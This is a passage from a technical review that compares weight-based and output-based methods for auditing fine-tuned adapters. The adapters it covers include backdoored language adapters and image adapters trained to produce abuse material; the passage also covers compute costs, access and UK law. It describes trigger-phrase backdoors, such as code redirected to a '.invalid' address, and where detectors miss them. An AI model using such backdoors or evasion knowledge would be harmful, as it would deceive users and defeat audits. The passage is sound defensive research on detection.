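The method in the second row looks as good as the first, but the control shows that it scores the same with any adapter. It therefore uses practically nothing from the weights and writes what a typical skill would contain. Running the adapter gave roughly twice the best score that did depend on the weights. In the last two rows, Swadha and colleagues train a small writer on top of the adapted model, much as Goel and colleagues do.

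The weights held enough information for a separate weight-only program to pick the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. Swadha and colleagues argue that turning weights into text is hard because the reader must work out what the network would do with them, whereas when the adapter is run, the network does that computation itself. Kabra and colleagues found the same difficulty in tiny networks. Their reader could not learn to simulate a small MLP in one pass, but it simulated whole toy transformers with 99% accuracy once ordinary code handled the steps between matrix multiplications. Even so, the LoRAcle's gap of 0.87 nats between right and wrong adapters is far larger than the 0.001 nats for the method in the second row. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but it suggests that the failure is specific to that method rather than general to weight-only reading.

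The advantage of running the adapter nearly vanished when the adapter did not store the document's text. Swadha and colleagues made a second set of adapters by training only on answers that followed a skill, without the skill's text. Most uploaded adapters are probably closer to these. The same writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions, although the adapters still provided about half of the skill's benefit. A writer trained on 45 adapters of this kind reached only about 7%.

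One method uses an agent that runs the base and adapted models side by side and writes down the differences. In one test, two adapters for a text-based household game had each learned a pointless habit, such as typing "inventory" just before the winning move. The agent stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never the wrong one. But useful instructions from the agent do not prove that it learned anything from the adapter. With an ordinary adapter for the same game, the agent's instructions raised the base model's success rate from 25% to 58%. Instructions written after studying an unrelated adapter raised it to 52%, because a capable agent can guess most of what a good player does.

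### One page of weights, one page of outputs

Bulut's study compares the approaches on the question a reviewer would ask, whether a model does anything security-relevant beyond its brief. A program condenses the evidence to one page, which a language model reads along with the brief and six example tasks. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase makes the model under review write code that contacts an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

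The weight page has two tables of 40 rows. For the first, the program takes the strongest output directions of every matrix that writes to the model's running state, translates them into words with the logit lens, and lists the words that rarely appear for clean fine-tunes. For the second, it feeds the vector of each of the 115 different tokens in the example answers into the last layer's MLP, once with the base weights and once with the new ones, and lists the five words whose scores rise most. Most rows on any page are noise, such as punctuation that clean fine-tunes also change. The row that reveals the backdoor shows that the update raises the score of "invalid" where the model would write "test". The method passes no text through the network, but it is at the edge of the weight-only category because building the second table involves running one component on 115 vectors.

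The reviewer described the redirect correctly for all 40 models it flagged. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 models, but it flagged 41 when he removed the same number of other rows. The page accounts for most of the reviewer's success, since a short script that looked for a new word in a web address also found 40. However, the script flagged 26 of 320 clean models, while the reviewer flagged 7.

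The page works much better for this backdoor than for others. The reviewer flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra web request and described the change correctly for only one. It missed all 12 models that altered a single character of the address. Another language model proposed two further kinds of harmful change, and the reviewer flagged 2 of the 16 models with those changes. The instructions also listed the destination of requests as a security concern, which pointed the reviewer towards the main backdoor.

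To produce the output page, the program runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on each of the six tasks with its answer, which takes twelve forward passes. At each position, it records the tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as probable, treating any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001. It keeps the tokens recorded in at least three tasks. The same reviewer then reads the list.

| Models | Flagged from the weight page | Flagged from the output page |
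|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference on full fine-tunes could be chance (p = 0.07), but the difference on adapters could not. The output page works even though none of the six tasks contains the trigger, because training on the backdoor also made "invalid" slightly more probable when the trigger is absent. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% is enough to put the word in the list. Neither this comparison nor the Activation Difference Lens would detect a backdoor that has no effect on ordinary inputs.

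The weight page failed on adapters because it contained almost no relevant evidence. Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, so the second table, which covers only the last layer's MLP, was empty. The first table covers only the parts of attention that write to the running state, so it omits changes to queries and keys. Half of the adapters changed all four attention projections, and the rest changed only the query and value projections. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, all of them from the four-projection group. The word may be missing in other cases because the logit lens skips the later layers, which can turn an attention update into a preference for a particular word.

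The output page confirms that the adapters had learned the backdoor, but the reviewer never received most of the weights that carried it, so these results do not show that adapters are unreadable. PEFTGuard detects familiar backdoors almost perfectly from query and value updates alone, and the LoRAcle for the 30-billion-parameter model takes in directions from all four attention projections. Bulut did not test adapters that change the last layer's MLP, whose changes would have appeared in the second table.

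## What does each approach cost?

Reading u₁ from an image adapter should take under a second on an ordinary processor, while Gaussian probing with 1,024 noise samples takes about 25 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The work of building a detector rarely offsets this difference in time, because both methods need a labelled collection of adapters for each base model. Using fewer noise samples would shorten probing proportionally, but nobody has published a test of how few would be enough.

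### Operations per image adapter

Finding u₁ takes roughly (d + k)r² + r³ operations, which is about half a million for a layer with 1,280 outputs, 768 inputs and rank 16, or about 8.5 million for 16 such layers. Ten of the 16 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 are narrower than this and need fewer operations, but the formula leaves out constant factors that could raise the count perhaps tenfold. The main term grows with the square of the rank, so at rank 256 the formula gives about 2.4 billion operations for the 16 layers.

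Gaussian probing with 1,024 samples and 30 steps takes 30,720 passes through the denoiser. *BK-SDM* (2023) reports that one pass through the U-Net denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes 339 billion multiply-adds for a 512 by 512 picture. The figure should also hold for version 1.5, which has the same number of parameters according to *KDC-Diff* (2025). Probing one adapter therefore takes about 10¹⁶ multiply-adds, roughly a billion times the count for u₁. Even if constant factors make u₁ take ten times as much computation as the formula suggests, a platform could read about 4,000 rank-16 adapters with the computation needed for a single denoiser pass.

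Recording only the middle block does little to reduce the computation, because each step needs the finished output of the step before, so only the last of the 30 passes could stop halfway. Leaving out the decoder doesn't save much either. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) puts denoising at over 90% of the computation even with only ten steps, and the figures in *BK-SDM* put it at 87% with 25. A noise sample therefore takes nearly as much computation as a picture, and probing an adapter with 1,024 of them takes about as much as generating 900 or more pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that generating and inspecting pictures doesn't scale to a whole platform. Their method removes the work of writing prompts and reviewing pictures, but with this many samples it doesn't reduce the computation.

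### The bill for 100,000 uploads

*BK-SDM* reports that one U-Net pass took 0.049 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The table multiplies this time by the number of passes, assuming 512 by 512 pictures processed one at a time. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one such card.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Denoiser passes | Time per adapter | 100,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
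| u₁ | 0 | Under 1 second (CPU) | Under 28 CPU-hours |
| Probing, 4 samples | 120 | 6 seconds | 160 GPU-hours |
| Probing, 512 samples | 15,360 | 12.5 minutes | 20,900 GPU-hours |
| Probing, 1,024 samples | 30,720 | 25 minutes | 41,800 GPU-hours |

The time for u₁ is a cautious estimate, because Africa and colleagues say only that the analysis runs on a CPU. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle computed a different statistic from 196 update matrices in under a second on one CPU thread, and u₁ needs only 16 matrices. At the 0.78 milliseconds per matrix that Han and colleagues measured, the arithmetic would take about 12 milliseconds, so reading the file from disk may well take longer than analysing it.

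The probing times would be shorter with a newer GPU, lower numerical precision or larger batches. Probing is impractical without a GPU, because 1,024 samples would take two days per adapter at the 5.63 seconds per pass that *BK-SDM* reports for a server CPU.

These costs are high but affordable for a large company. At an assumed price of 50 cents per GPU-hour, probing with 1,024 samples costs about 21 cents per adapter, or $21,000 for 100,000 adapters. That might be too expensive for a volunteer-run site, and probing even one adapter might be impractical for a user with a laptop.

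Stable Diffusion 1.5 also takes unusually little compute to run. In the platform sample that Africa and colleagues examined, 68.7% of the adapters belonged to the FLUX family, 18.5% to SDXL and only 4.0% to Stable Diffusion 1.5. FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the time per pass rose only in proportion to the parameter count, 512 samples would take 2.9 hours per adapter on the same card, or 292,000 GPU-hours for 100,000 adapters. Four samples would take 82 seconds per adapter, or 2,300 GPU-hours in total. The true times are probably higher, because FLUX's transformer applies most of its weights to every patch of the picture, while Stable Diffusion's U-Net applies many of its weights to a shrunken version.

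### Whether fewer noise samples would do

In the test on real CSAM adapters for FLUX, probing missed none with only four samples per adapter, which is the best evidence that a few samples can be enough. The extra false alarms in that test may come from the small number of samples, from FLUX itself or from the adapters collected for it, but the experiment doesn't show which.

In theory, the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four samples give an error 16 times as large as 1,024 do. But every adapter receives the same noise, and any error they share shifts their features equally, without affecting the comparison between them. Only error that differs between adapters can distort the comparison, and it may be small.

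Suriyakumar and colleagues support this with a check on different subsets of the noise. Their classifiers could not tell the averages apart at any subset size on any of the three base models. But this check did not measure whether averages over small subsets still separate harmful adapters from harmless ones.

Measuring this would take little compute. The researchers' program stores the activations for every sample and every step before averaging them. If they kept those files, they could average over 4, 16 or 64 samples, retrain the linear classifier and plot its accuracy without running the denoiser again. They could also use the files to check whether the first few of the 30 steps are enough, which would reduce the compute further. Africa and colleagues could do the same for age and animal genus. They describe 1,024 samples as the strongest configuration they ran, which implies that they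 also tried some that needed less compute, but they compare only the strongest with u₁.

If four samples were enough, the time needed for probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would fall by a factor of 256, to six seconds per adapter. A platform could then choose between the methods mainly on accuracy.

### Language adapters

For language adapters, the two approaches differ less in compute, and some weight-only detectors need a lot of it. Pitzalis and colleagues timed three of these detectors on the same backdoored news adapters for Llama-2-7B.

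| Detector | Training | Classifying the test adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Five-statistic detector | 1.45 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Z-PEFT | 30.7 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| PEFTGuard | 24 hours (stopped at the limit) | 73 minutes |

Z-PEFT spends nearly all its time computing singular values. Classifying the finished features took 1.1 seconds. If the 26.8 minutes of feature extraction during training covered the 850 adapters in the training set, each adapter took about 1.9 seconds. PEFTGuard is slow because its input is large. Pitzalis and colleagues list only CPU cores and memory for their machines, so a GPU would probably narrow the gap. The fastest detector scored close to chance on these adapters.

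Lelle's battery of 21 prefixes and 60 test injections makes 1,260 prompts per adapter, and the adapted model writes at most five tokens in reply to each. Lelle gives no running time, so the figures here are a rough estimate. A language model needs about one multiply-add per parameter for each token it processes. If each prompt is 100 tokens long, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds for the whole battery, a fiftieth of the computation needed to probe a Stable Diffusion adapter with 1,024 samples. At the speed implied by the RTX 3090 timing, that takes about half a minute per adapter, or 800 GPU-hours for 100,000 adapters. The time rises in proportion to the number of prefixes, so guarding against more kinds of trigger makes every check slower.

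Other methods that run the model can use even less compute. The Activation Difference Lens uses middle-layer activations from only the first five tokens of each of its 10,000 texts. In a model that processes text from left to right, later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the examiner can cut each text to five tokens and stop halfway through the network. This means running 50,000 tokens through half the layers, compared with about 130,000 through all of them for the battery. The examiner needs to compute the base model's activations only once for all adapters. Bulut's output page takes twelve forward passes, although a language model then has to read the page. Adding an investigating agent, as Minder and colleagues did, can easily take more compute than collecting the activations.

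### Storage

A platform may want to keep the features so it can apply an improved classifier later without examining every adapter again. At four bytes per number, u₁ takes 50 kilobytes per adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, or 5 gigabytes for 100,000 adapters. The total is 33 gigabytes on SDXL, where the feature is longer.

The averaged feature from Gaussian probing can be even smaller. If the examiner records only the 1,280 channels of the middle block and averages over positions in the picture, 100,000 adapters need about half a gigabyte. Studying smaller sample sizes would require keeping every sample and step separate, which takes 157 megabytes per adapter, or almost 16 terabytes for all 100,000. The platform could keep this full record for a few thousand adapters and store only averages for the rest.

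PEFTGuard's input is far larger, at about 4 gibibytes per Llama-2-7B adapter. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated that the inputs for their 850 training adapters would fill 3.3 tebibytes of memory, while Z-PEFT's features for the same adapters took 164 mebibytes. They had to load each adapter from disk whenever PEFTGuard needed it, which slowed training considerably, since training goes through the whole collection several times. Size matters less in screening, where a platform can expand one adapter, classify it and discard the expanded version.

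### Building the detector

One u₁ detector needs fewer adapters than the roughly 4,730 that Africa and colleagues trained. That total covers three base models, experiments with hidden triggers and mixed subjects, and several control groups. The seven-subject detector for Stable Diffusion 1.5 used 957 adapters, and the age detector used 300, or 150 on FLUX.

A first version may need fewer training adapters than this. In a six-category test of how few examples u₁ needs, 18 training adapters in all gave an AUROC of about 0.87, and 480 gave about 0.97. A platform could therefore build a rough detector for a new base model quickly and improve it as the collection grows.

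Training such a collection takes a modest amount of computing. In the CivitAI sample that Suriyakumar and colleagues examined, the median adapter had about 1,700 training steps. Each step runs the denoiser forwards and then backwards, which takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes. With one picture per step, training an adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take the equivalent of about 5,100 forward passes, or four minutes on the RTX 3090. At that rate, 18 adapters take just over an hour, 480 take 33 hours and 957 take 66 hours. Larger batches would increase these figures proportionally.

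By the same estimate, probing an adapter with 512 samples takes three times as much computation as training it. In the controlled study by Suriyakumar and colleagues, training took about 278 steps on average. With one picture per step, probing an adapter with 1,024 samples took about 37 times as much computation as training it. Covering all three base models probably took 6,000 adapters, unless the researchers divided their 2,000 among them.

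Detectors for only two families of base models, FLUX and SDXL, would cover 87% of the adapters in the platform sample, provided that the detectors also work on the many modified versions of those models.

If a platform builds both detectors from the same collection, u₁ takes less total compute from the first upload. Setup compute matters more if the platform can get a trained probing classifier from someone else but must train 957 adapters of its own to use u₁. Using u₁ would then save enough compute to offset those 66 GPU-hours after about 320 uploads if probing takes 512 samples per adapter, or after about 41,000 uploads if four samples were enough.

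By a similar calculation, Lelle's battery takes less compute than his weight statistic when few language adapters share a base model and rank. Recalibrating the statistic for a new base model or rank requires training clean adapters, and his main experiment used four. Training each one processed 3,200 examples, so by the same three-pass estimate it took about as much compute as running the battery eight times. If a combination of base model and rank has fewer than about 30 uploads, running the battery on all of them takes less compute than training four clean adapters. On the 7B model, the extra training would have been wasted, because no threshold separated the two groups.

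People's time may cost more than any of this computation. Someone has to choose and check the pictures for each category in an image collection. The battery needs almost no training data, but it needs test inputs with known answers for the adapter's task. Lelle took his from a public dataset of prompt injections. A platform that hosts adapters for thousands of tasks would have to find or write test inputs for each one.

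## What access does each approach need?

A weight-only detector usually needs only the adapter file and the name of the base model. A detector that runs the adapted model also needs the base model's weights, a machine that can run them, and suitable inputs. Whoever builds a detector usually also needs a collection of other adapters, which is hardest to obtain when the target is CSAM.

Every method in the table needs the adapter file. The last column applies only to whoever builds the detector, since anyone can use a finished detector without the collection used to build it.

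| Method | Base model | Hardware | Inputs | Other adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (image) | Name | CPU | None | Labelled by subject, per base model |
| 20-number detector, Z-PEFT, PEFTGuard (language) | Name | CPU, preferably a GPU for PEFTGuard | None | Harmless and backdoored, per base model |
| Spread of update norms (language) | Name | CPU | None | A few clean ones, per base model and rank |
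| Update directions with the J++-lens (language) | Weights, to build the lens | GPU, to build the lens | Ordinary text, to build the lens | None |
| LoRAcle (language) | Weights | GPU | Questions | Thousands, with descriptions |
| Gaussian probing (image) | Weights | GPU | Random noise | Labelled by subject, per base model |
| PAIA (image) | Weights | GPU | About 10 pictures of the target and 100 to 200 of other subjects | None |
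| Battery of prefixes (language) | Weights | GPU | Guessed triggers and test inputs with known answers | A few clean ones, to set the threshold |
| Activation Difference Lens (language) | Weights | GPU | Ordinary text | None |
| Introspection adapter (language) | Weights | GPU | Questions | Hundreds, with known behaviours |

Three of these methods, PAIA and the two lenses, need no other adapters. However, PAIA needs pictures of the target, and the lenses produce lists of words that somebody has to interpret.

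Yuan and colleagues point out that anyone who uses a LoRA has to load the base model with it, so an examiner can normally get the same copy. This is harder if the uploader has merged the LoRA into the base model or named the wrong base, or if the base model's weights are not public.

### Adapters merged into the base model

At rank 32, a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up about 25 megabytes, and the full model about 5 gigabytes. Some people share the full model with the adapter already added, so the file contains only the sums W′ = W₀ + BA. Subtracting W₀ recovers the update. If the examiner subtracts the weights of a different base model, W₁, the result is

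W′ − W₁ = BA + (W₀ − W₁).

The second term is the difference between the two base models, which can easily be much larger than the update. The singular values offer a partial check on whether the base is right. With the right base, at most r of them should be clearly above zero, while the wrong base will usually give many more. A full fine-tune also gives many more, so a high count does not prove that the base is wrong.

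Rounding can also remove part of the update. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If merging adds less than half that amount to a weight of 0.02, the stored weight does not change. A rank-one update with a singular value of 0.1, spread over a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, has a typical entry of 0.1/4,096 = 0.000024, so merging it would leave most weights near 0.02 unchanged. The recovered difference still describes the merged model correctly, because that model lost the same changes, but it may be a poor record of the original adapter.

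Gaussian probing does not require the subtraction, because it feeds noise to the adapted model and a merged model is already adapted. The examiner only has to know which base model's classifier to use. PAIA and the Activation Difference Lens compare the adapted model with its base, but an approximate base may be enough for the lens. Its results hardly changed when Minder and colleagues used the original pretrained models instead of the exact models that fine-tuning started from.

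### Adapters that name the wrong base model

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, propose two checks for public language adapters. The first compares the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the one the examiner intends to use, and requires an exact match. The second computes the total size of the update over all layers,

‖Δ‖ = √(Σ ‖sBA‖²), where s is the scaling constant from the configuration file,

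and rejects the adapter if the result is not above 1.0.

They searched Hugging Face for adapters for one Llama model and one Mistral model and drew 40 at random from each set of results. Only 6 of the 80 passed both checks. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had almost no effect. Three more searches, for other base models, gave 12 passes out of 120. These figures show how often a search returns an adapter for some other model, not how often uploaders name the wrong base. For example, an adapter whose file correctly names version 0.2 of a model counts as a mismatch if the search was for version 0.3. Such mismatches are still a good reason to read the configuration file first.

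The public page of one real adapter misleadingly described it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. The two models have the same architecture, so the adapter loads without an error. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a merge of four sound adapters, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%.

A short test of outputs did not reveal the mislabelling. The test measured how much each adapter changed Llama 3.1's next-word probabilities on ten prompts. The mislabelled adapter scored 0.10, within the range of 0.01 to 0.42 for the four sound ones. Only the configuration file revealed the error, so none of the checks would have caught it if that file had also been wrong.

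If an adapter's page names the wrong base model, an examiner using a weight-only detector may choose the wrong classifier, although the adapter's weight update is the same whichever base is named. An examiner who runs the adapted model must decide which base to use. If the adapter was trained on Llama 3 but its page lists Llama 3.1, running it on Llama 3 shows what its maker trained it to do, while running it on Llama 3.1 shows what happens to a user who trusts the page.

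The size check can flag adapters too weak to change the model's answers. One adapter that its uploader listed as a coding specialist had a total size of 0.02 and left the answers unchanged. Because u₁ does not depend on size, an image detector based on it could classify an adapter this weak with high confidence. The threshold of 1.0 comes from six language adapters, though, so a platform would have to choose its own for image models. Aharon and colleagues say that any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5 gives the same decisions, but they accepted an adapter with a size of 1.07, so the upper limit should be about 1.07.

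### Models behind an interface

Some providers let users send prompts and receive answers but do not release the weights. An outside examiner then cannot decompose the weight update or record activations, which rules out most of the methods in the table. The examiner also cannot use introspection adapters, because they have to be added to the model's weights.

For language models, the battery of prefixes still works because it needs only the model's answers. Diff Mining and Bulut's output page need token probabilities from both the adapted model and its base, so they work only if the interface returns these in enough detail. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, the investigating agent's results showed that prompts alone can be a poor substitute for access to the model's internals.

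An image interface returns only images, so an outsider can test the model behind it only by generating them. Where the law forbids attempts to generate CSAM, an outsider therefore cannot lawfully test whether the model was trained to produce it. The provider has the weights, so it could run u₁ or Gaussian probing itself or let an auditor do so on its premises.

### Laws on generating images

Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that even attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions. An examiner there therefore cannot use output-based detection to check whether an adapter was trained to produce it.

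Gaussian probing never decodes a picture, and Suriyakumar told Zewe that the researchers "never run the model all the way to the end". It is unclear from the paper whether the final denoising step finishes. A platform could stop that step once it has recorded the activations, because the method uses nothing computed afterwards. Stopping there would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because the latent from the previous step would still exist and a decoder could turn it into a picture.

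A platform cannot lawfully hold the example pictures that PAIA would need for CSAM, but the police can. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a national database of millions of abuse files from police investigations. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to models that featured 128 named victims. An authorised body could in principle use PAIA, perhaps with ordinary photographs, to test whether an adapter has learned a particular victim's likeness, though nobody has reported doing this.

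The u₁ method does not run any model, so laws on generating images do not affect it. But the examiner must still have the adapter, and possessing it may itself become an offence.

### Possession and authorised testing in the United Kingdom

When the government published the factsheet in May 2026, it was already illegal in the UK to make or possess AI-generated abuse images, but the fine-tuned models that produce them were still legal. Sections 72 to 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it illegal throughout the UK to make, possess or supply such a model (a "CSA image-generator" in the Act). The maximum sentence will be five years. The definition covers programs, electronic information and services, so it could apply to an adapter file, a merged model or a model behind an interface.

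The text published in August 2026 marks all three sections as not yet in force. The Act became law on 29 April, but only some of its provisions started on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, provisions without a date of their own start on a day the Secretary of State chooses.

Once the offence is in force, a person will be able to avoid conviction by proving that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. This defence might protect a researcher who holds harmful adapters to test a detector, but the researcher would have to prove it after being charged, so it offers less certainty than permission in advance. The intelligence services and Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, have separate defences.

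A hosting platform does not commit the offence by storing a user's upload if it does not know that the file is an image-generator and removes it promptly on finding out. The Act does not say whether a detector's flag counts as knowledge. A flag alone probably shouldn't count if only one in 43 is correct, as in the earlier example. The standard is stricter for someone who has downloaded an adapter, because their defence requires that they had no "cause to suspect" what it was, and a flag might well give them cause.

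The Act also provides a way to get permission in advance. Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explained the plan while the Act was still a bill, says that existing law either blocks companies from testing whether an AI model can produce this material or exposes them to significant legal risk. The process has three stages.

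1. The government drafts regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities where their powers are affected.
2. Parliament approves the draft.
3. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers, without another vote in Parliament.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow it to be withdrawn, charge fees and make breaches punishable by a fine. Section 111 does not authorise anyone by itself, so it does not protect a tester until all three stages are complete. The press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives the Internet Watch Foundation as an example of a charity that ministers could authorise.

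This defence could cover more than reading weights, because the offences it can apply to include making indecent images of children as well as possessing an image-generator. Regulations could therefore allow an authorised tester to generate images, which would make output-based detection of CSAM models lawful for that tester. The Act defines testing as investigating whether a technology was made for, or can produce, prohibited material, together with activities connected to that investigation. Running a detector on a suspicious adapter clearly fits this definition, but training new harmful adapters as examples for a detector might not.

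### Who holds the harmful adapters

A detector trained on lawful proxies, as u₁ was, needs harmful adapters only for testing on the real target. Gaussian probing needed them for training as well.

Suriyakumar and colleagues obtained access through bodies they describe only as authorised entities. Three of the researchers work for Thorn, a non-profit that develops child protection technology. The team says it never possessed or trained a CSAM adapter and that all such data stayed with the authorised bodies. This suggests that the tests ran on those bodies' own systems, although the paper does not describe the arrangement. The researchers withheld details about the adapters to stop readers from finding them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the labels or repeating the test.

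Computing u₁ takes only a short program and an ordinary processor, so the limits that restricted probing to four noise samples per FLUX adapter would matter less. The u₁ vectors could then leave the secure system while the adapters stayed inside. Nobody could rebuild a working adapter from these vectors alone, because they lack the singular values and input directions.

### Use by platforms and agencies

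No platform or agency has publicly confirmed that it uses Gaussian probing. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that organisations "may" start to deploy it in partnership with Thorn, and Zewe names hosting platforms and law enforcement as possible users. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, CivitAI's online image generator uses a modified model intended to prevent CSAM, but the company still relies on reports from users and outside organisations to find harmful uploads.

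A platform that adopted a detector would also need a way to confirm its flags. For most kinds of content, a reviewer can generate a few pictures with the adapter and look at them. For CSAM, the platform could check the adapter's description and sample gallery or run a second detector, but it could not lawfully generate a picture to confirm the flag. It would have to choose between removing the adapter on statistical evidence and referring it to a body with the legal authority to investigate.

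## Do the two approaches see different things, and what is gained by using both?

A weight-only detector covers every change an adapter makes to the model, including changes that no input will ever trigger, while a detector that runs the adapted model registers only the changes that affect its output on the chosen inputs. On image adapters, combining the two approaches nearly halved the error rate of the better one. Nobody has measured how often both detectors wrongly flag the same harmless adapter, so it is unknown whether combining them would also eliminate most of a platform's false alarms.

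The small update matrix that illustrated u₁ also illustrates this difference:

ΔW = [[1.5, 3], [2, 4]].

The update's single piece, of strength 5.59, responds to inputs along (1, 2) and pushes the output along (0.6, 0.8), so it adds nothing to the output for the input (2, −1). An examiner who ran the layer only on that input would conclude that the adapter does nothing, though decomposing the matrix would reveal the whole update. Real layers have many more inputs that the update doesn't affect. In a layer with 768 inputs, a rank-16 update has no effect along 752 independent input directions.

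A detector that relies on u₁ can also make the opposite mistake and describe a part of the adapter that does nothing in use. Suppose the adapter also has a weaker piece of strength 1, which responds to (2, −1) and pushes the output along (−0.8, 0.6). If every input the layer receives in use is a multiple of (2, −1), the strong piece never acts. The input (2, −1) now changes the output by (−1.79, 1.34), but u₁ is still (0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to every change the adapter makes in practice.

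Suriyakumar and colleagues consider it a strength of Gaussian probing that it downplays changes of this kind. That is reasonable if the inputs these changes affect never occur. But an examiner knows only which inputs the test included, and the test probably left out a backdoor's trigger, which somebody will later supply.

### Subjects hidden behind a trigger word

Africa and colleagues built an image version of this problem by training 60 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw faces of a particular age group only when the prompt contained "sks person". They added harmless pictures to the training so that the adapters would otherwise behave normally. Another 60 adapters were trained on an age group without hiding it. A classifier using u₁ recovered the age group perfectly for the open adapters and with an AUROC of 0.83 for the hidden ones, where chance is 0.5. Among the hidden adapters,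 the AUROC was 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths, which implies about 0.85 for adults.

These samples are small. If the 60 hidden adapters were divided evenly among the three ages, a standard approximation gives the score for youths a 95% range of roughly 0.53 to 0.83, so it may be barely better than chance. The range for children starts at about 0.9, well above chance.

The result fits the argument for reading the output side of an update, because a trigger word is a cue and u₁ does not depend on the cue. The lower score probably comes from the harmless pictures, which add other output directions. However, Africa and colleagues seem to have trained a separate classifier for each group. If so, they have not shown that a detector trained on open adapters would recognise an age group hidden behind a trigger, which matters because a platform would rarely have labelled examples of hidden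 adapters. They also report that u₁ separated the hidden adapters from the open ones perfectly, but the harmless pictures alone could explain that.

Nobody has published Gaussian probing scores for these 120 adapters, although such scores would test the difference between the two approaches unusually directly. Probing runs without a prompt, so the trigger phrase never reaches the cross-attention layers. If the adapter's effect on age depends entirely on that phrase, the activations will contain no sign of it. But the dependence may be only partial, since Bulut's language backdoors left a faint trace even without the trigger, and an image adapter might do the same.

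### Parts of the model that a detector leaves out

Detectors of either kind can miss an adapter because they examine only part of the model. Gaussian probing, for instance, misses adapters that change only the text encoder unless it also records that encoder's activations, which is why recording them raised recall on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 28 percentage points. The u₁ method may also miss these adapters, since Africa and colleagues did not test it on a text encoder.

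The weights are useful even to an examiner who prefers to run the model. An adapter file contains a separate pair of matrices for each layer it changes, and Africa and colleagues could identify the kinds of layer changed from the files alone for 92.4% of the adapters in their platform sample. A platform can therefore find adapters that change only the text encoder without running the model, and send them to a detector that covers the text encoder.

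An attacker who targets either approach can defeat it. No single method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both kinds of attack, so they advise auditors to use methods from both approaches.

### Combining u₁ with Gaussian probing

Africa and colleagues had both features for 860 of their seven-subject adapters and tried three ways of combining the features. The first joins them into one vector and trains a single classifier on it. The second trains a classifier on each feature and averages the two classifiers' probabilities. The third, a router, uses the prediction of whichever classifier is more confident about each adapter.

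| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ alone | 0.975 | 0.743 |
| Gaussian probing alone | 0.986 | 0.816 |
| The three combinations | 0.993 to 0.995 | 0.879 to 0.901 |

The improvement in AUROC looks tiny because AUROC was already near its maximum. Balanced accuracy better reflects what a platform would notice. Probing alone misidentifies the subject of about 18% of adapters, compared with about 10% for the best combination.

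The two features correct each other within a subject, so the gain does not come only from using each feature for the subjects it handles best, such as u₁ for age and probing for birds. Africa and colleagues checked this by sending every adapter to the better method for its true subject, which no real examiner could do. The AUROC was 0.988, lower than for any of the three combinations. The router chose u₁ for 52% of the adapters, which also suggests that neither feature merely supplements the other.

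The router's score also limits how often both classifiers can be wrong about the same adapter. The router always gives one of the two classifiers' answers, so it can be right only if at least one of them is. Its balanced accuracy is at least 0.879, so both can be wrong about at most 12% of adapters. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about roughly 5% (the product of their error rates, 0.257 × 0.184), but the true overlap could be anywhere up to 12%.

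Using both approaches takes about as much compute as probing alone, because probing already requires running every adapter and u₁ adds almost no computation. A platform that already uses probing therefore has little reason to leave u₁ out. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a platform that only reads weights, which would have to start running every adapter. The benefit of combining the two is also unproven outside this benchmark. Each subject's pictures come from a different source, so some of what the features add to each other may be information about the source.

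### Flagging an adapter if either test does

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle combined his two detectors for language adapters by flagging an adapter if either the outlier gap from the battery of prefixes is above 0.025 or the spread of the update norms is above 1.052 × 10⁻⁴.

The case for the rule rests on six poisoned adapters. When the battery contained no RFC citations, each adapter was missed by at least one of the battery's two statistics. The weight statistic caught all six, though the closest was within 1% of the threshold. Lelle concludes that the combined detector is perfect whatever prefixes the battery contains.

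This is too generous, because the weight statistic alone had already separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, so the battery contributed nothing to the perfect score. The threshold of 0.025 also comes from a battery that includes RFC citations. Without them, the highest outlier gap among the clean adapters was 0.028, so the rule as written would flag at least one of them.

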